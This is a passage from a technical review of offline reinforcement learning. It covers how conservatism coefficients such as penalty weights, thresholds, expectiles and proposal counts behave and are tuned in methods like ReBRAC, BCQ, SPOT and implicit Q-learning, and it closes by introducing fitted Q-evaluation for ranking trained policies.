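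The two weights work on different scales. The researchers divide by the size of the Q-values in the actor's objective, as in TD3+BC, but w₂ acts inside the critic's target, in units of reward. Its effect also accumulates, so if a policy departs from the data by the same amount at every step, its total penalty can be up to γ / (1 − γ) times the penalty for one step. That is 99 times when γ is 0.99 and 999 times when γ is 0.999, the value the researchers used on AntMaze. This may partly explain why they searched critic weights of up to 0.5 on the robots and the hand, but only around 0.001 on AntMaze.

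The table gives the weights that did best in the simulator, with the actor weight first and the critic weight second.

| Source of the data | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.001, 0.1 | 0.001, 0.01 | 0.01, 0 |
| Medium | 0.001, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.001 | 0.05, 0.1 |
| Medium-replay | 0.01, 0.001 | 0.05, 0.5 | 0.05, 0.01 |
| Medium-expert | 0.01, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01 |
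| Expert | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.1, 0.001 | 0.01, 0.5 |

The actor weights follow a pattern similar to the one Shimizu and colleagues found for a penalty on the critic. They were relatively large for HalfCheetah and Hopper datasets that include expert runs, but not for the corresponding Walker2d datasets. Since two quite different methods show the same exception, the evidence suggests that it comes from the Walker2d data rather than from tuning noise. The critic weights follow no visible pattern.

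Using separate weights for ReBRAC's actor and critic penalties probably matters little. Averaged over the D4RL tasks, ReBRAC scored 72.2 with both penalties, 71.5 without the critic's, and 11.4 without the actor's. With one weight shared by both penalties, it scored 71.6, and on AntMaze the shared weight did slightly better than two separate ones (76.9 against 75.3). A user who can't run a simulator would lose almost no performance by tuning one weight instead of two.

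However, Tarasov and colleagues searched for the best shared weight, so this result doesn't show how much performance a user would lose by using one fixed value for every dataset. As a rougher indication, a pair of weights picked at random from their search range scored 12 to 15 points below the best of 15 or 20 pairs, depending on the group of tasks. A sensible default should lose less than that.

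Some design choices mattered far more than either arrangement of the weights. Removing layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the critic's network, cut the average score from 72.2 to 38.0 and the AntMaze score to zero. Returning the discount factor γ to the usual 0.99 cut the AntMaze score from 75.3 to 21.0. A user who sees only a poor result may therefore blame the conservatism coefficient when the cause is the network or the discount factor.

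### Fixed weights and adaptive weights

ReBRAC takes its name from BRAC, a framework that Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019) used in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* to compare many ways of penalising departures from the behaviour policy. They trained partly competent policies for four simulated robots, added different kinds of noise, and recorded five datasets of a million transitions for each robot. For each variant and robot, they searched six learning rates and five penalty strengths and kept the combination that performed best on average across the robot's five datasets.

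Researchers compared a fixed penalty weight with one that adjusts during training to keep the policy's distance from the data below a threshold, much as in the adaptive version of conservative Q-learning. Both usually produced policies much better than the partly trained ones, but the fixed weight had a small, consistent advantage. The researchers tuned both the fixed weight and the adaptive method's threshold, so the comparison was fair, and it gives no reason to expect an adaptive weight to reduce tuning.

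BEAR, introduced in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, sets a threshold on the policy's distance from the data and adjusts a penalty weight to enforce it. At the recommended threshold of 0.05, the weight kept rising throughout training, which implies that the policy almost never met the constraint. Wu and colleagues conclude that BEAR was in effect running with a large penalty weight. The threshold therefore would not have worked as the permitted distance a user meant to set. Conservative Q-learning fails in a similar way when its threshold can't be met.

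The choice of distance measure made little difference to the best scores. Wu and colleagues tried a kernel-based distance, the Wasserstein distance and two ways of calculating the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Each needed its own range of weights, such as 0.1 to 10 for the KL divergence and 3 to 300 for the kernel-based distance. The KL divergence seemed inferior at first because the researchers had reused settings tuned for the kernel-based distance. Penalising the critic's target as well as the actor gave slightly better results at the best settings but was slightly more sensitive to the choice of settings.

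They also checked whether the critic's average values could guide the choice without a simulator, and found them a poor indicator of performance even when they looked reasonable. On smaller datasets, preliminary runs suggested that settings that worked across random seeds were hard to find. This is discouraging because many offline users have only a small log.

Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna (2021) prove in *BRAC+* that, under mild assumptions, the Q-values can diverge despite a penalty on the policy. They add a separate term to the critic's training to prevent this.

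### A good action that the log rarely contains

The previous section's example, with one state and two actions, shows how a distance penalty can reduce the learned policy's reward. The behaviour policy takes a common action 90% of the time, for an average reward of 0.5, and a rare action 10% of the time, for an average of 1.0. Suppose this time that both averages are accurate, so the best policy always takes the rare action.

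If a rare action makes up 10% of the log and earns a reward of 1.0, and a common action makes up the other 90% and earns 0.5, the policy that maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty of weight α takes the rare action with probability proportional to 0.1 · exp(1.0 / α) and the common one with probability proportional to 0.9 · exp(0.5 / α). It takes the rare action only 15% of the time at α = 1, 50% at α = 0.228 and 94% at α = 0.1. The penalty limits use of the rare action because it penalises differences from the behaviour policy's density, meaning how often that policy takes each action. Always taking the rare action gives a KL divergence of ln(1 / 0.1) = 2.3, which would rise to 4.6 if the action made up only 1% of the log.

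A support constraint allows any action whose probability in the data is above a threshold. If the threshold is below 0.1, the rare action is allowed and the policy always takes it. If the threshold is above 0.1, the policy takes the common action and earns 0.5. The exact threshold doesn't matter as long as it is on the right side of 0.1, and it doesn't depend on the size of the rewards.

The squared distance in TD3+BC has another problem in this situation. A strong penalty pulls the policy towards the average of the logged actions, which can lie outside the support. If the common action is the number 0 and the rare one is 1, the average penalty for an action x is 0.9x² + 0.1(1 − x)², which is lowest at x = 0.1, an action that may appear nowhere in the log. In a driving log, the average action would hit an obstacle if half the drivers passed it on the left and half on the right.

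Wu and colleagues looked for this advantage of support constraints in the BRAC experiments, but found no clear benefit from measures designed to match only the support. They suspect that on simulated robots, noisy behaviour leads to varied states rather than varied actions within one state, so the log seldom contains a clear choice like the one above. They expect the distinction to matter more in problems with few states or only one decision.

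### Filtering sampled actions, and a threshold on samples

BCQ, introduced by Fujimoto and colleagues, restricts which actions the policy can choose. It trains a generative model to imitate the logged actions. In each state, the model generates n actions, a second network adjusts each by at most Φ, and the policy takes the adjusted action with the highest Q-value.

Both n and Φ are conservatism coefficients, and raising either loosens the constraint. With one proposal and no adjustment, BCQ imitates the log. With very many proposals and an adjustment as wide as the whole range of actions, the constraint disappears and BCQ behaves like ordinary Q-learning. The number of proposals also sets a soft threshold on probability, so the support is roughly the set of actions with a probability above 1/n. Ten proposals include an action of probability 0.1 about 65% of the time, but an action of probability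 0.01 only about 10% of the time. With 100 proposals, the second action is included about 63% of the time.

The version of BCQ for discrete actions discards an action if its estimated probability, divided by that of the most probable action in the state, is below a threshold. A threshold of 0 keeps every action, and a threshold of 1 keeps only the most probable one.

In the BRAC comparison, Wu and colleagues varied BCQ's Φ from 0.005 to 0.5, around the recommended 0.05. BCQ consistently improved on the partly trained policies, but even with the best Φ it was clearly worse than a well-tuned KL penalty. They note that tuning BCQ's other settings might have helped, and n is an obvious candidate. In a later comparison by Omi and colleagues on 49 datasets, BCQ outperformed implicit Q-learning with published settings but did worse than it after tuning.

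BEAR limits the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the learned policy and the behaviour policy. It estimates the MMD by drawing a few actions from each policy and comparing how similar they are within each set and across the two. A limit near zero forces the learned policy to imitate the behaviour policy, and a very high limit removes the constraint.

With a large sample, MMD measures differences in density. In the two-action example, if the two actions count as completely dissimilar, the squared discrepancy is 1.62 for a policy that always takes the rare action and 0.02 for one that always takes the common action. The argument for calling BEAR a support constraint depends on using fewer samples. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* found in experiments that, with a small to moderate number of samples, the discrepancy from the behaviour policy is similar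 to the discrepancy from a uniform distribution over the same support, though this is not guaranteed. The number of samples thus affects what the threshold constrains, and a user who changes one may have to change the other.

### A penalty on improbable actions

SPOT, from *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022), handles the support constraint more directly. It starts from the rule that an action is allowed if its density under the behaviour policy exceeds a cut-off. The paper shows that the best allowed policy's loss in value is at most 1 / (1 − γ) times the largest error that the cut-off introduces into a single update. That error depends on the unknown optimal values, so a user can't compute the setting from this bound, just as they can't from the theorem for conservative Q-learning.

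The rule would have to hold in every state, which is impractical to enforce, so Wu and colleagues make two approximations. They require the logarithm of the density to exceed a cut-off only on average, and they then turn this requirement into a penalty. The actor maximises the mean of

Q(s, π(s)) + λ · log β(π(s) | s),

where β is now an estimate of the behaviour policy's density, and the Q-values are normalised as in TD3+BC. The cut-off has disappeared, and the weight λ has taken its place.

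Within the support, this makes the method weigh an action's frequency against its value, much as a density penalty does, even though the method was derived from a support constraint. If we leave out the normalisation for simplicity, the objective in the two-action example is 0.5 + λ · log 0.9 for the common action and 1.0 + λ · log 0.1 for the rare one. The policy takes the rare action only if λ is below 0.228, the same value at which the KL penalty gave the two actions equal probability. At λ = 0 there is no constraint. At very large values the policy takes the most common action in each state, which is narrower than imitation, since an imitator would still take the rare action a tenth of the time.

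Wu and colleagues also vary λ, and report that SPOT learns better policies than earlier policy constraint methods do at the same strictness. If that holds generally, it favors SPOT over BEAR or TD3+BC, but it doesn't help a user decide how strict the constraint should be.

*Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restores the sharp boundary. Its penalty is zero inside the support and jumps to λ at the cut-off, so the policy can take any supported action without penalty, however rare. SPOT's gradual penalty discourages rare actions even when they are good. However, the sharp penalty needs a more accurate density estimate, especially near the boundary, where the data are thinnest. An error there changes SPOT's penalty only slightly but can switch the sharp one fully on or off. According to the paper, the usual density model is too inaccurate for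 this, so the method uses a diffusion model, which requires more computation.

### Avoiding unlogged actions during training

Implicit Q-learning needs no density estimate and never evaluates an action outside the dataset during training (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*). It trains a second function, V(s), to predict a high value among the logged actions. The critic's target, r + γ · V(s′), uses this prediction instead of the maximum over all next actions.

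V minimises an asymmetric squared error that weights the squared difference between Q(s, a) and V(s) by η where Q(s, a) is higher and by 1 − η where it is lower. The solution is called an expectile, and η is one of the method's two conservatism coefficients. At η = 0.5 the weights are equal, so V is the average value of the logged actions. *HOFLON* (2025) explains that as η approaches 1, V approaches the highest value the logged actions support.

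In the two-action example, V solves

(1 − η) · 0.9 · (V − 0.5) = η · 0.1 · (1.0 − V).

This gives V = 0.55 at η = 0.5, 0.60 at 0.7, 0.75 at 0.9, 0.84 at 0.95 and 0.96 at 0.99. V is lower when the better action is rarer; if that action made up only 1% of the log, V at η = 0.9 would be 0.54 instead of 0.75. The expectile therefore works as a gradual support constraint, which gives little weight to a rare action unless η is very close to 1. Unlike a penalty weight, η keeps its meaning when rewards are rescaled, since multiplying all the rewards by 100 multiplies V by 100.

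The second coefficient, κ, applies when the method extracts a policy by imitating the logged actions, each weighted by exp(κ · (Q(s, a) − V(s))). Papers call κ the temperature or inverse temperature. At κ = 0 the policy copies the behaviour policy, and at very large values it takes the logged action with the highest value. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes the same range. In the example, the policy takes the rare action 33% of the time at κ = 3, 50% at 4.4 and 94% at 10. A KL penalty of weight 1/κ gives the same probabilities, so implicit Q-learning has something close to a support constraint in its critic and a density penalty in its policy. The right κ depends on the reward scale because the formula doesn't normalise the Q-values.

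Tarasov and colleagues tuned both coefficients, trying four main values of the expectile η, from 0.5 to 0.95, and five of κ, from 0.5 to 10. On the 18 datasets for walking and running robots, the best η was 0.5 for three, 0.7 for seven, 0.9 for four and 0.95 for four. It was at least 0.9 for all three datasets from random policies, which makes sense because a random policy's average action is poor and the method has to pick out the exceptions. On AntMaze, the best η was at least 0.9 for five of the six datasets, and the best κ was 6 or 10 for all six. It is reasonable to start with a high η if a log is known to come from poor or haphazard behaviour, but the results for better data offer little guidance.

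### How much easier a support constraint is to tune

In the two-action example, any threshold from just above zero to just below 0.1 gives the best policy. This advantage shrinks when the values have to be estimated from data. With 20 visits to the state, an action whose probability is right at a threshold of 0.05 appears in the log about once, so its average reward is almost useless as an estimate of its value. With 10,000 visits, it appears about 500 times. A sensible threshold therefore depends on how many examples the log contains of the rarest actions it allows, and on how noisy the rewards are. Where nearly every state occurs once, as with most robots, the user can't count the examples and has to rely on a network to generalise between similar states.

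For continuous actions, the cut-off also applies to a density rather than a probability, and the scale of a density depends on the number of action dimensions. If a Gaussian behaviour policy varies each motor command with a standard deviation of 0.1, the density at its centre is about 63 for Hopper, which has three motors, and about 4,000 for HalfCheetah, which has six. A cut-off of 100 would then forbid every action on Hopper but allow a wide range on HalfCheetah. A cut-off may therefore not transfer from one robot to another even if it doesn't depend on the reward scale, and normalising the Q-values doesn't fix this.

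The user also has to estimate the density. This can be tuned offline, because fitting a model to logged actions is supervised learning and the likelihood of held-out actions can guide its settings. But that likelihood depends mostly on common actions, so it may be a poor guide to accuracy among the rare ones, where the cut-off falls. *Constrained Policy Optimization with Explicit Behavior Density for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also objects that SPOT uses only a lower bound on the density. SPOT's variational autoencoder may fit badly when the logged actions form several separate clusters. An underestimate makes a safe action look unsupported. In SPOT's own tests, a tighter bound didn't improve results, which is somewhat reassuring.

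Zhang and colleagues' method, CPED, replaces the autoencoder with a flow model, which turns simple random noise into actions through reversible steps and so yields an exact density for the fitted model. They train it partly against a second network that learns to distinguish generated actions from real ones, and partly to maximise the likelihood of the logged data, with another coefficient to balance the two objectives. CPED also varies the weight of its constraint during training, which addresses the objection that one weight can't suit both an untrained critic and a trained one. However, a user without a simulator can't check this schedule of weights any better than a constant one. Better density estimates make the boundary of the data's support more reliable, but they don't determine how strict the constraint should be.

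Tarasov and colleagues' results allow a partial test of the claim, if implicit Q-learning counts as the method closest to a support constraint. For each method, they calculated the expected score of one setting drawn at random from its search range and the expected best score among several such settings. The standard deviation follows the ± sign, and the number of policies tried is in brackets.

| Tasks | Method | One random setting | Best of several |
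|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running robots | TD3+BC | 49.8 ± 21.4 | 67.8 (5) |
| | Implicit Q-learning | 65.0 ± 9.1 | 74.0 (20) |
| | ReBRAC | 62.0 ± 17.1 | 76.0 (20) |
| AntMaze | TD3+BC | 6.9 ± 7.0 | 15.5 (5) |
| | Implicit Q-learning | 29.8 ± 15.5 | 54.7 (20) |
| | ReBRAC | 67.9 ± 10.0 | 80.4 (15) |
| Adroit | TD3+BC | 23.6 ± 19.9 | 46.4 (5) |
| | Implicit Q-learning | 53.1 ± 0.7 | 54.2 (20) |
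| | ReBRAC | 44.1 ± 18.4 | 59.1 (20) |

Implicit Q-learning was the safest choice on the walking robots and Adroit for a user who could try only one setting. On Adroit, its settings hardly affected its score. On AntMaze, choosing its settings at random gave a score 25 points below its best, twice the drop for ReBRAC, and even its best score was below ReBRAC's average.

The width of each search range affects these figures. The actor weights tried for ReBRAC spanned a factor of 100 on the robot tasks but only 6 on AntMaze, where the researchers evidently had a good idea of which values would work. Much of ReBRAC's apparent robustness on AntMaze may come from that narrow range, which a user with a new task wouldn't know in advance.

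## A sweep of 160,000 training runs and the defaults drawn from it

A user with a new task often doesn't know which range of values to search. Benchmark researchers can try wide ranges on many simulated tasks and look for values that consistently do well. Omi and colleagues did this by training 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, which used nearly a million GPU-hours. The largest earlier study in their comparison trained 6,750 policies.

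Half of the datasets come from Atari games and half from continuous control, where actions are numbers such as motor commands. Four of the algorithms have a conservatism coefficient: conservative Q-learning, ReBRAC, BCQ and implicit Q-learning. The other six are forms of imitation.

### Settings and seeds

For most combinations of algorithm and dataset, the researchers tried 200 configurations, using random search and a method that favours regions where earlier trials did well. They ran each finished policy for 100 episodes in the simulator, so tuning one algorithm on one dataset took about 20,000 simulated episodes.

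Results varied more across configurations than across random seeds in 92% of combinations, or 83% when outlying configurations are excluded. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of configuration relative to that of the seed. The researchers apparently trained each configuration only once, so the differences between configurations include variation between seeds. They also measured seed variation only at a good configuration, at the 95th percentile, and bad configurations can be more erratic, as some of Shimizu and colleagues' runs without a penalty were.

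Within the top quarter of configurations, changing the settings caused about as much variation in scores as changing the seed. This is partly because selecting the highest scores narrows their spread. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard deviation relative to the mean would be seven times smaller in the top quarter than overall. Still, a user who has reached the top quarter has little to gain from further tuning, since another seed could change the result as much as another setting.

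In continuous control, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 trials, and Omi and colleagues recommend that many as a practical compromise. The ranking of the algorithms took more trials to settle. On Atari, the ranking became fairly stable after 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept improving.

### The most influential setting for each method

To measure how much a setting matters, the researchers calculated the Spearman correlation ρ between its value and the score across all trials on a dataset. They ignored the sign and divided by the total for all the settings of that algorithm:

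share of setting h = |ρ_h| / (sum of |ρ_j| over all settings j).

The table gives medians over the 57 continuous-control datasets for the most influential setting of each method, and for its conservatism coefficients.

| Method | Setting | Absolute correlation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | Threshold τ | 0.204 | 15.3% |
| | Multiplier on the penalty | 0.068 | 6.2% |
| ReBRAC | Actor penalty weight | 0.703 | 36.8% |
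| | Critic penalty weight | 0.141 | 8.7% |
| BCQ | Discount factor γ | 0.173 | 13.7% |
| | Number of proposed actions | 0.087 | 6.3% |
| Implicit Q-learning | Actor learning rate | 0.256 | 32.5% |
| | Expectile η | 0.085 | 10.4% |
| | Inverse temperature κ | 0.081 | 11.3% |

ReBRAC's actor penalty correlates with the score about five times as strongly as the method's next most influential setting, the discount factor (0.142). This agrees with Tarasov and colleagues' finding that the actor penalty matters far more than the critic penalty. The correlation is also strong partly because Omi and colleagues varied both ReBRAC weights from 0.00001 to 1, a far wider range than Tarasov and colleagues used, which includes more values that are plainly wrong.

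The other correlations are modest. With 200 trials, even a setting with no effect would have a median absolute correlation of about 0.05 by chance, because taking absolute values makes every chance correlation positive. In conservative Q-learning, the threshold's correlation is clearly above that level, but the penalty multiplier's is barely above it.

The penalty weight may still matter in other settings. In continuous control, Omi and colleagues used the adaptive version of conservative Q-learning, which adjusts α automatically. This adjustment can offset much of any change in the multiplier, so the threshold is the coefficient to tune in this version.

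On Atari, the learning rate was the most influential setting for all five methods tested:

| Method on Atari | Absolute correlation for the learning rate |
|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 0.655 |
| Decision Transformer | 0.465 |
| BCQ | 0.234 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.233 |
| Cloning of the best episodes | 0.233 |

Decision Transformer imitates logged episodes after being given a target return. For conservative Q-learning, the penalty weight α ranked a distant second to the learning rate, at 0.143. The gap is partly due to the search ranges, since the learning rate varied by a factor of 1,000 and α only by a factor of 20, from 0.1 to 2. Using the whole tuning budget on α while keeping a poor learning rate would still be a mistake.

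The most influential setting often changed from one dataset to another, especially in continuous control, so the top setting in the table may not matter most on a new task. But the overall ranking does not seem to depend on extreme values. When the researchers discarded 10% or 25% of the runs at the edges of the search ranges, the leading setting stayed the same for every algorithm.

### Effects that a rank correlation can miss

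A Spearman correlation measures how consistently the score rises or falls as a setting increases. With a conservatism coefficient, the score may do neither, since performance can suffer when the constraint is too loose or too strict. If five increasing penalty weights give scores of 20, 60, 90, 60 and 20, the correlation is zero, even though the choice of weight changes the score by up to 70 points. If the scores are 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54, the correlation is 1, but the choice changes the score by at most 4 points.

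The low values for implicit Q-learning's expectile and inverse temperature could therefore mean that these settings have little effect, or that their best values lie in the middle of the range. The published shares can't distinguish the two, and they omit the direction of each effect. A correlation of 0.703 shows that the actor penalty matters in ReBRAC, but not whether to raise or lower it. The researchers have released the scores and settings of every policy, so others could check both.

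The sweep left out some relevant values. The implicit Q-learning search stopped at an expectile of 0.9, but Tarasov and colleagues found that 0.95 was best on several datasets. In continuous control, the BCQ search varied the number of proposed actions but not Φ, which limits how far the method can adjust them. The discount factor may have ranked first partly because the search left out Φ, the main alternative.

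BCQ's Atari results need particular caution. It scored close to zero on most games, so its correlations mainly separate bad runs from slightly less bad ones. The search varied a setting called "action flexibility", which appears to be the discrete version's probability threshold, between 0.01 and 0.1. If so, every trial allowed any action at least a tenth as probable as the most probable one, and a stricter threshold might have scored better.

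Omi and colleagues checked whether their ranges were too narrow by counting the trials with at least one setting within 5% of an edge. These trials were barely more common among the top 10% than overall. For BCQ, they made up 85.4% of the top 10% and 85.2% of all trials. But with so many trials close to some edge, this check could easily miss one badly placed range.

### Conservative Q-learning after tuning

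Conservative Q-learning ranked last of the ten methods in continuous control, even after 200 trials per dataset. Each score is the average over the top quarter of trials, normalised so that 1 is the dataset's average return. On expert data from HalfCheetah, conservative Q-learning scored 0.04 and plain behaviour cloning scored 0.96. On the simplest AntMaze dataset, conservative Q-learning scored 0.01, compared with 1.04 for implicit Q-learning.

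A programming error seems unlikely, because Omi and colleagues also ran the original code with its published settings and got comparable results on the tasks that the two experiments shared. A separate reimplementation in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) supports this. On D4RL's expert data for Hopper, conservative Q-learning scored 1.4 and cloning scored 109.5 on the 100-point scale. On the more varied medium-replay data for the same robot, conservative Q-learning scored 103.0 and cloning only 25.0. Conservative Q-learning may therefore be especially fragile on narrow expert data, which is also where cloning works well.

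This makes the sensitivity results less useful to someone using conservative Q-learning. The threshold was its most influential setting, but on many tasks no threshold in the search made the method competitive. On those tasks, a user would gain more from changing the algorithm than from tuning the coefficient. Conservative Q-learning did much better on Atari, finishing third of five behind both cloning methods, which have no conservatism coefficient. All the Atari data came from expert policies, which helps the cloning methods.

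### Defaults from other tasks

Omi and colleagues also used the sweep to choose settings for tasks outside it. For each algorithm, they pooled the top 10% of trials from each available training task. The default for each numerical setting is the median of the pooled values. For settings searched on a logarithmic scale, such as the learning rate, they took the median of the logarithms. For categorical settings, they used the most common value.

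They tested the recipe in five rounds, each with five tasks that were not used to choose the defaults. The test covered six algorithms, including all four with a conservatism coefficient, and compared three ways of choosing their settings. The interquartile mean is the average score after discarding the highest and lowest quarters of scores. The optimality gap is the average shortfall below a score of 1, so lower is better.

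| Settings | Interquartile mean | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults of the d3rlpy software library | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Transferred defaults | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Full tuning on the target task | 0.93 | 0.27 |

The transferred defaults achieved half the gain from full tuning by either measure, with no policy evaluated on the target task. An offline user needs only the published numbers and one training run to use them.

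However, the library defaults were a weak baseline. For each setting, Omi and colleagues estimated the region that contained 80% of the good values on a held-out task and checked whether the default fell inside it. The transferred defaults fell inside 61% to 83% of the time, depending on the algorithm, compared with 33% to 63% for the library defaults and 52% to 63% for values drawn at random from the search range. By this measure, the library defaults were probably worse than random draws for some algorithms. The gain over settings a careful user would take from the original papers could be smaller than the gain from 0.47 to 0.70.

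The recipe also sets everything at once, including learning rates and network sizes, and the results combine six algorithms, two of which have no conservatism coefficient. For example, the learning rate could account for much of the improvement in implicit Q-learning. The test therefore supports transferring a whole configuration, but it doesn't measure how well a conservatism coefficient transfers by itself.

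### When a median works for a conservatism coefficient

The tuned weights reported in earlier papers allow a rough check. Tarasov and colleagues listed the best ReBRAC actor weights for 15 datasets from walking and running robots. The median, 0.01, is the best weight on seven of the datasets and within a factor of ten of the best on the other eight. A user who had tuned on any 14 of the datasets and used the median weight for the remaining one would also have chosen 0.01.

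Shimizu and colleagues' weights for their variant of conservative Q-learning are less encouraging. The median over the same kinds of data is 2, but the tuned weight for HalfCheetah's medium data was 0.05. Using the median as the default would make the weight 40 times too large on that dataset, where the score fell steadily as the weight rose. A median works as a default when good values for different tasks overlap, but it may not work for any of them if those values fall into separate groups.

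Taking the median of each setting separately can also break up combinations that work only together. If a high learning rate needs a strong penalty and a low one needs a weak penalty, the two medians may form a pair that no successful trial used. Omi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of individual settings does not account for such interactions, although their test evaluated complete configurations.

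The bigger limitation is that the recipe requires related tasks that someone can simulate. It is unclear how different the held-out tasks were from the others, because the paper often uses "environment" to mean a single dataset. A default tested on one Hopper dataset may therefore have drawn on trials from another. The researchers removed every variant of the target task from the training data for their algorithm recommendation tool, but they don't describe doing the same for the defaults.

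The source of the data may also matter. Omi and colleagues compared how the algorithms ranked on data from five kinds of source, including humans, trained policies and scripted controllers. The rankings agreed less across sources than across randomly chosen groups of the same sizes. If the best algorithm changes with the source, the best coefficient may too. None of the continuous-control datasets came from purely random policies, and in earlier studies the loosest constraints often did best on such data. A hospital or a water plant can use the published defaults as a starting point, but the test does not show that the defaults would recover half of the possible gain there.

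The recommendation tool uses properties of the log, such as its source and the average episode length, to suggest three algorithms. The best of the three scored an average of 0.030 below the best algorithm available, in normalised score, compared with 0.091 below when the suggestions were always the three strongest algorithms overall. But these scores were measured after tuning in the simulator, so an offline user would get a sensible shortlist and still have to choose the settings for each algorithm. A similar tool that predicted the conservatism coefficient from the log would be more useful here, and the released trials might make it possible to build one.

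### How many evaluations a benchmark score assumes

Transferred defaults use no evaluations on the target task before deployment. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* treats tuning on substitute tasks the same way, as a budget of one policy on the target. If researchers choose among N configurations by running them on the target, the budget is N. An offline user can learn little from a published score without knowing the budget behind it.

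Jackson and colleagues argue that many papers don't report how many online trials they used for tuning. They distinguish between training one policy and deploying it unchanged, and training several and using online trials to choose among them, which is the usual practice in benchmarks. Because the amount of tuning varies between papers, differences in published scores may partly reflect how much each team tuned.

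To fix this, they first define a method as an algorithm plus a range for each setting that stays the same across datasets. A paper that chooses a new range or value for each task in effect proposes a different method for each task. By this standard, *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports results for many methods under one name, since it follows earlier work in tuning the degree of conservatism for each task. *Entropy-Regularized Adjoint Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tunes on only two representative tasks from each domain, with four seeds, which is closer to what a user with related simulators could do.

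For a fair comparison, Jackson and colleagues train 20 policies with settings drawn from the fixed range, then simulate a user who can test eight of them. Each test is a single episode, and an algorithm decides which policy to test next. They repeat this 500 times and plot the true average return of the policy that looks best after each episode. ReBRAC was the best method at some number of test episodes on five of nine datasets, and implicit Q-learning on four.

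Counting episodes separately matters because one episode is a noisy measure of a policy. On Hopper's medium data, some ReBRAC policies had a lower average return than others but a higher maximum. Jackson and colleagues call these distractor policies. Suppose a good policy always scores 80, and a distractor scores 100 in 30% of episodes and 40 in the rest, for an average of 58. After one episode each, the user picks the distractor 30% of the time. With three such distractors, the chance that at least one beats the good policy rises to 66%. Testing more candidates can therefore make the choice worse if each gets only one episode. Jackson and colleagues saw larger temporary drops in performance as the number of candidates grew.

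At 100 episodes per policy, the 25 to 50 trials that Omi and colleagues recommend amount to 2,500 to 5,000 episodes on the target task. That is reasonable in a simulator but infeasible for most of the users offline learning is meant to serve.

The same experiments included three methods that learn a model of the environment and had originally been tested only on simulated walking and running. On other tasks, they never ranked higher than sixth of ten or beat behaviour cloning, at any budget. Jackson and colleagues attribute this partly to settings overfitted to the original tasks.

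A fixed range makes the budget explicit, but someone still has to choose the range. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopts Jackson and colleagues' suggested values, which give 56 combinations of actor and critic weights for ReBRAC but only nine combinations of expectile and inverse temperature for implicit Q-learning. Eight trials would cover nearly all of the options for implicit Q-learning but only a seventh of those for ReBRAC. The range also fixes the discount factor at 0.99, so no number of trials within it could test the value of 0.999 that Tarasov and colleagues found ReBRAC needed to do well on AntMaze.

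## Ranking trained policies by fitted Q-evaluation

After training several policies from a fixed search range, a user can rank them with fitted Q-evaluation, using only the log, to choose which one to deploy. The method trains a new critic for each policy while keeping the policy fixed, then uses that critic to estimate the policy's return. The estimates are most reliable for policies that stay close to the data, which makes it harder to use them to decide how close a policy should stay.

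### The algorithm

The user supplies the log and one trained policy π. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. It starts with a critic Q₀ whose weights are random.
2. For each logged transition (s, a, r, s′), it computes the target r + γ · Q₀(s′, π(s′)). The action π(s′) is what the candidate policy would do in s′, which may differ from what the log shows. If the episode ended at s′, the target is just r.
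3. It fits a new critic Q₁ to these targets by least squares, as in any supervised regression.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with Q₁ in place of Q₀, and so on for a set number of rounds.
5. It averages the final critic's values Q(s₀, π(s₀)) over the initial states in the log. This average is the estimated return.

Each round adds one more step of future reward to the critic's estimate. If an endless task pays 1 at every step and γ is 0.9, the true value is 10. A critic that starts at zero reaches 1 after one round, 1.9 after two and 2.71 after three, and continues to approach 10. With γ at 0.99, the influence of the random starting values falls below 1% after about 460 rounds.

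Versions of fitted Q-evaluation with large neural networks usually compute the targets from a frozen copy of the critic, which they replace periodically, instead of solving a full regression in each round. *DT²* (2026) uses this approach to compare policies when building digital twins (simulated copies of real systems). Paine and colleagues' published code replaces the copy every 100 updates, so the 250,000 updates in their experiments correspond to 2,500 rounds.

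### Why not use the critic from training

Actor-critic methods already produce a critic, and averaging its values over the initial states takes almost no compute. Fitted Q-evaluation uses the same kind of update and the same logged data, but leaves out the step that improves the policy. Paine and colleagues trace the name to a 2019 paper by Le, Voloshin and Yue.

Leaving out that step matters because training pushes the actor toward actions that the critic overrates, such as "fast" in the first section's example, which has an estimate of 15 and a true value of 2. A new critic might value the same action at 6 or 11, which is still too high, but the policy is now fixed and can't shift toward actions that the new critic overrates. This only helps if the two critics make different mistakes. They are trained on the same log, often with similar networks, so they may well make similar extrapolation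 errors.

A critic from training can also contain the conservatism penalty. In conservative Q-learning, a larger α lowers the critic's values, so ranking policies by those values partly reflects α rather than policy quality. Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization*, compare their method with conservative Q-learning on Hopper's medium-replay data. Their critic underestimated the true discounted return by 172 on average, and the critic from conservative Q-learning underestimated it by 143. Yet their policy had a normalised score of 104.3, against 48.6 for conservative Q-learning.

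Fitted Q-evaluation applies the same unpenalized objective to every candidate. This makes the estimates comparable, but leaves them without the protection against overestimation that the penalty provided during training.

### A test on ten simulated tasks

Paine and colleagues tested the method on four standard control tasks, four tasks in which a robot arm manipulates objects, and two in which a humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom runs through a corridor or over gaps. The arm and the humanoid had to rely partly on camera images. For each task, the researchers trained 256 policies with three algorithms that differ in how closely the policy follows the data:

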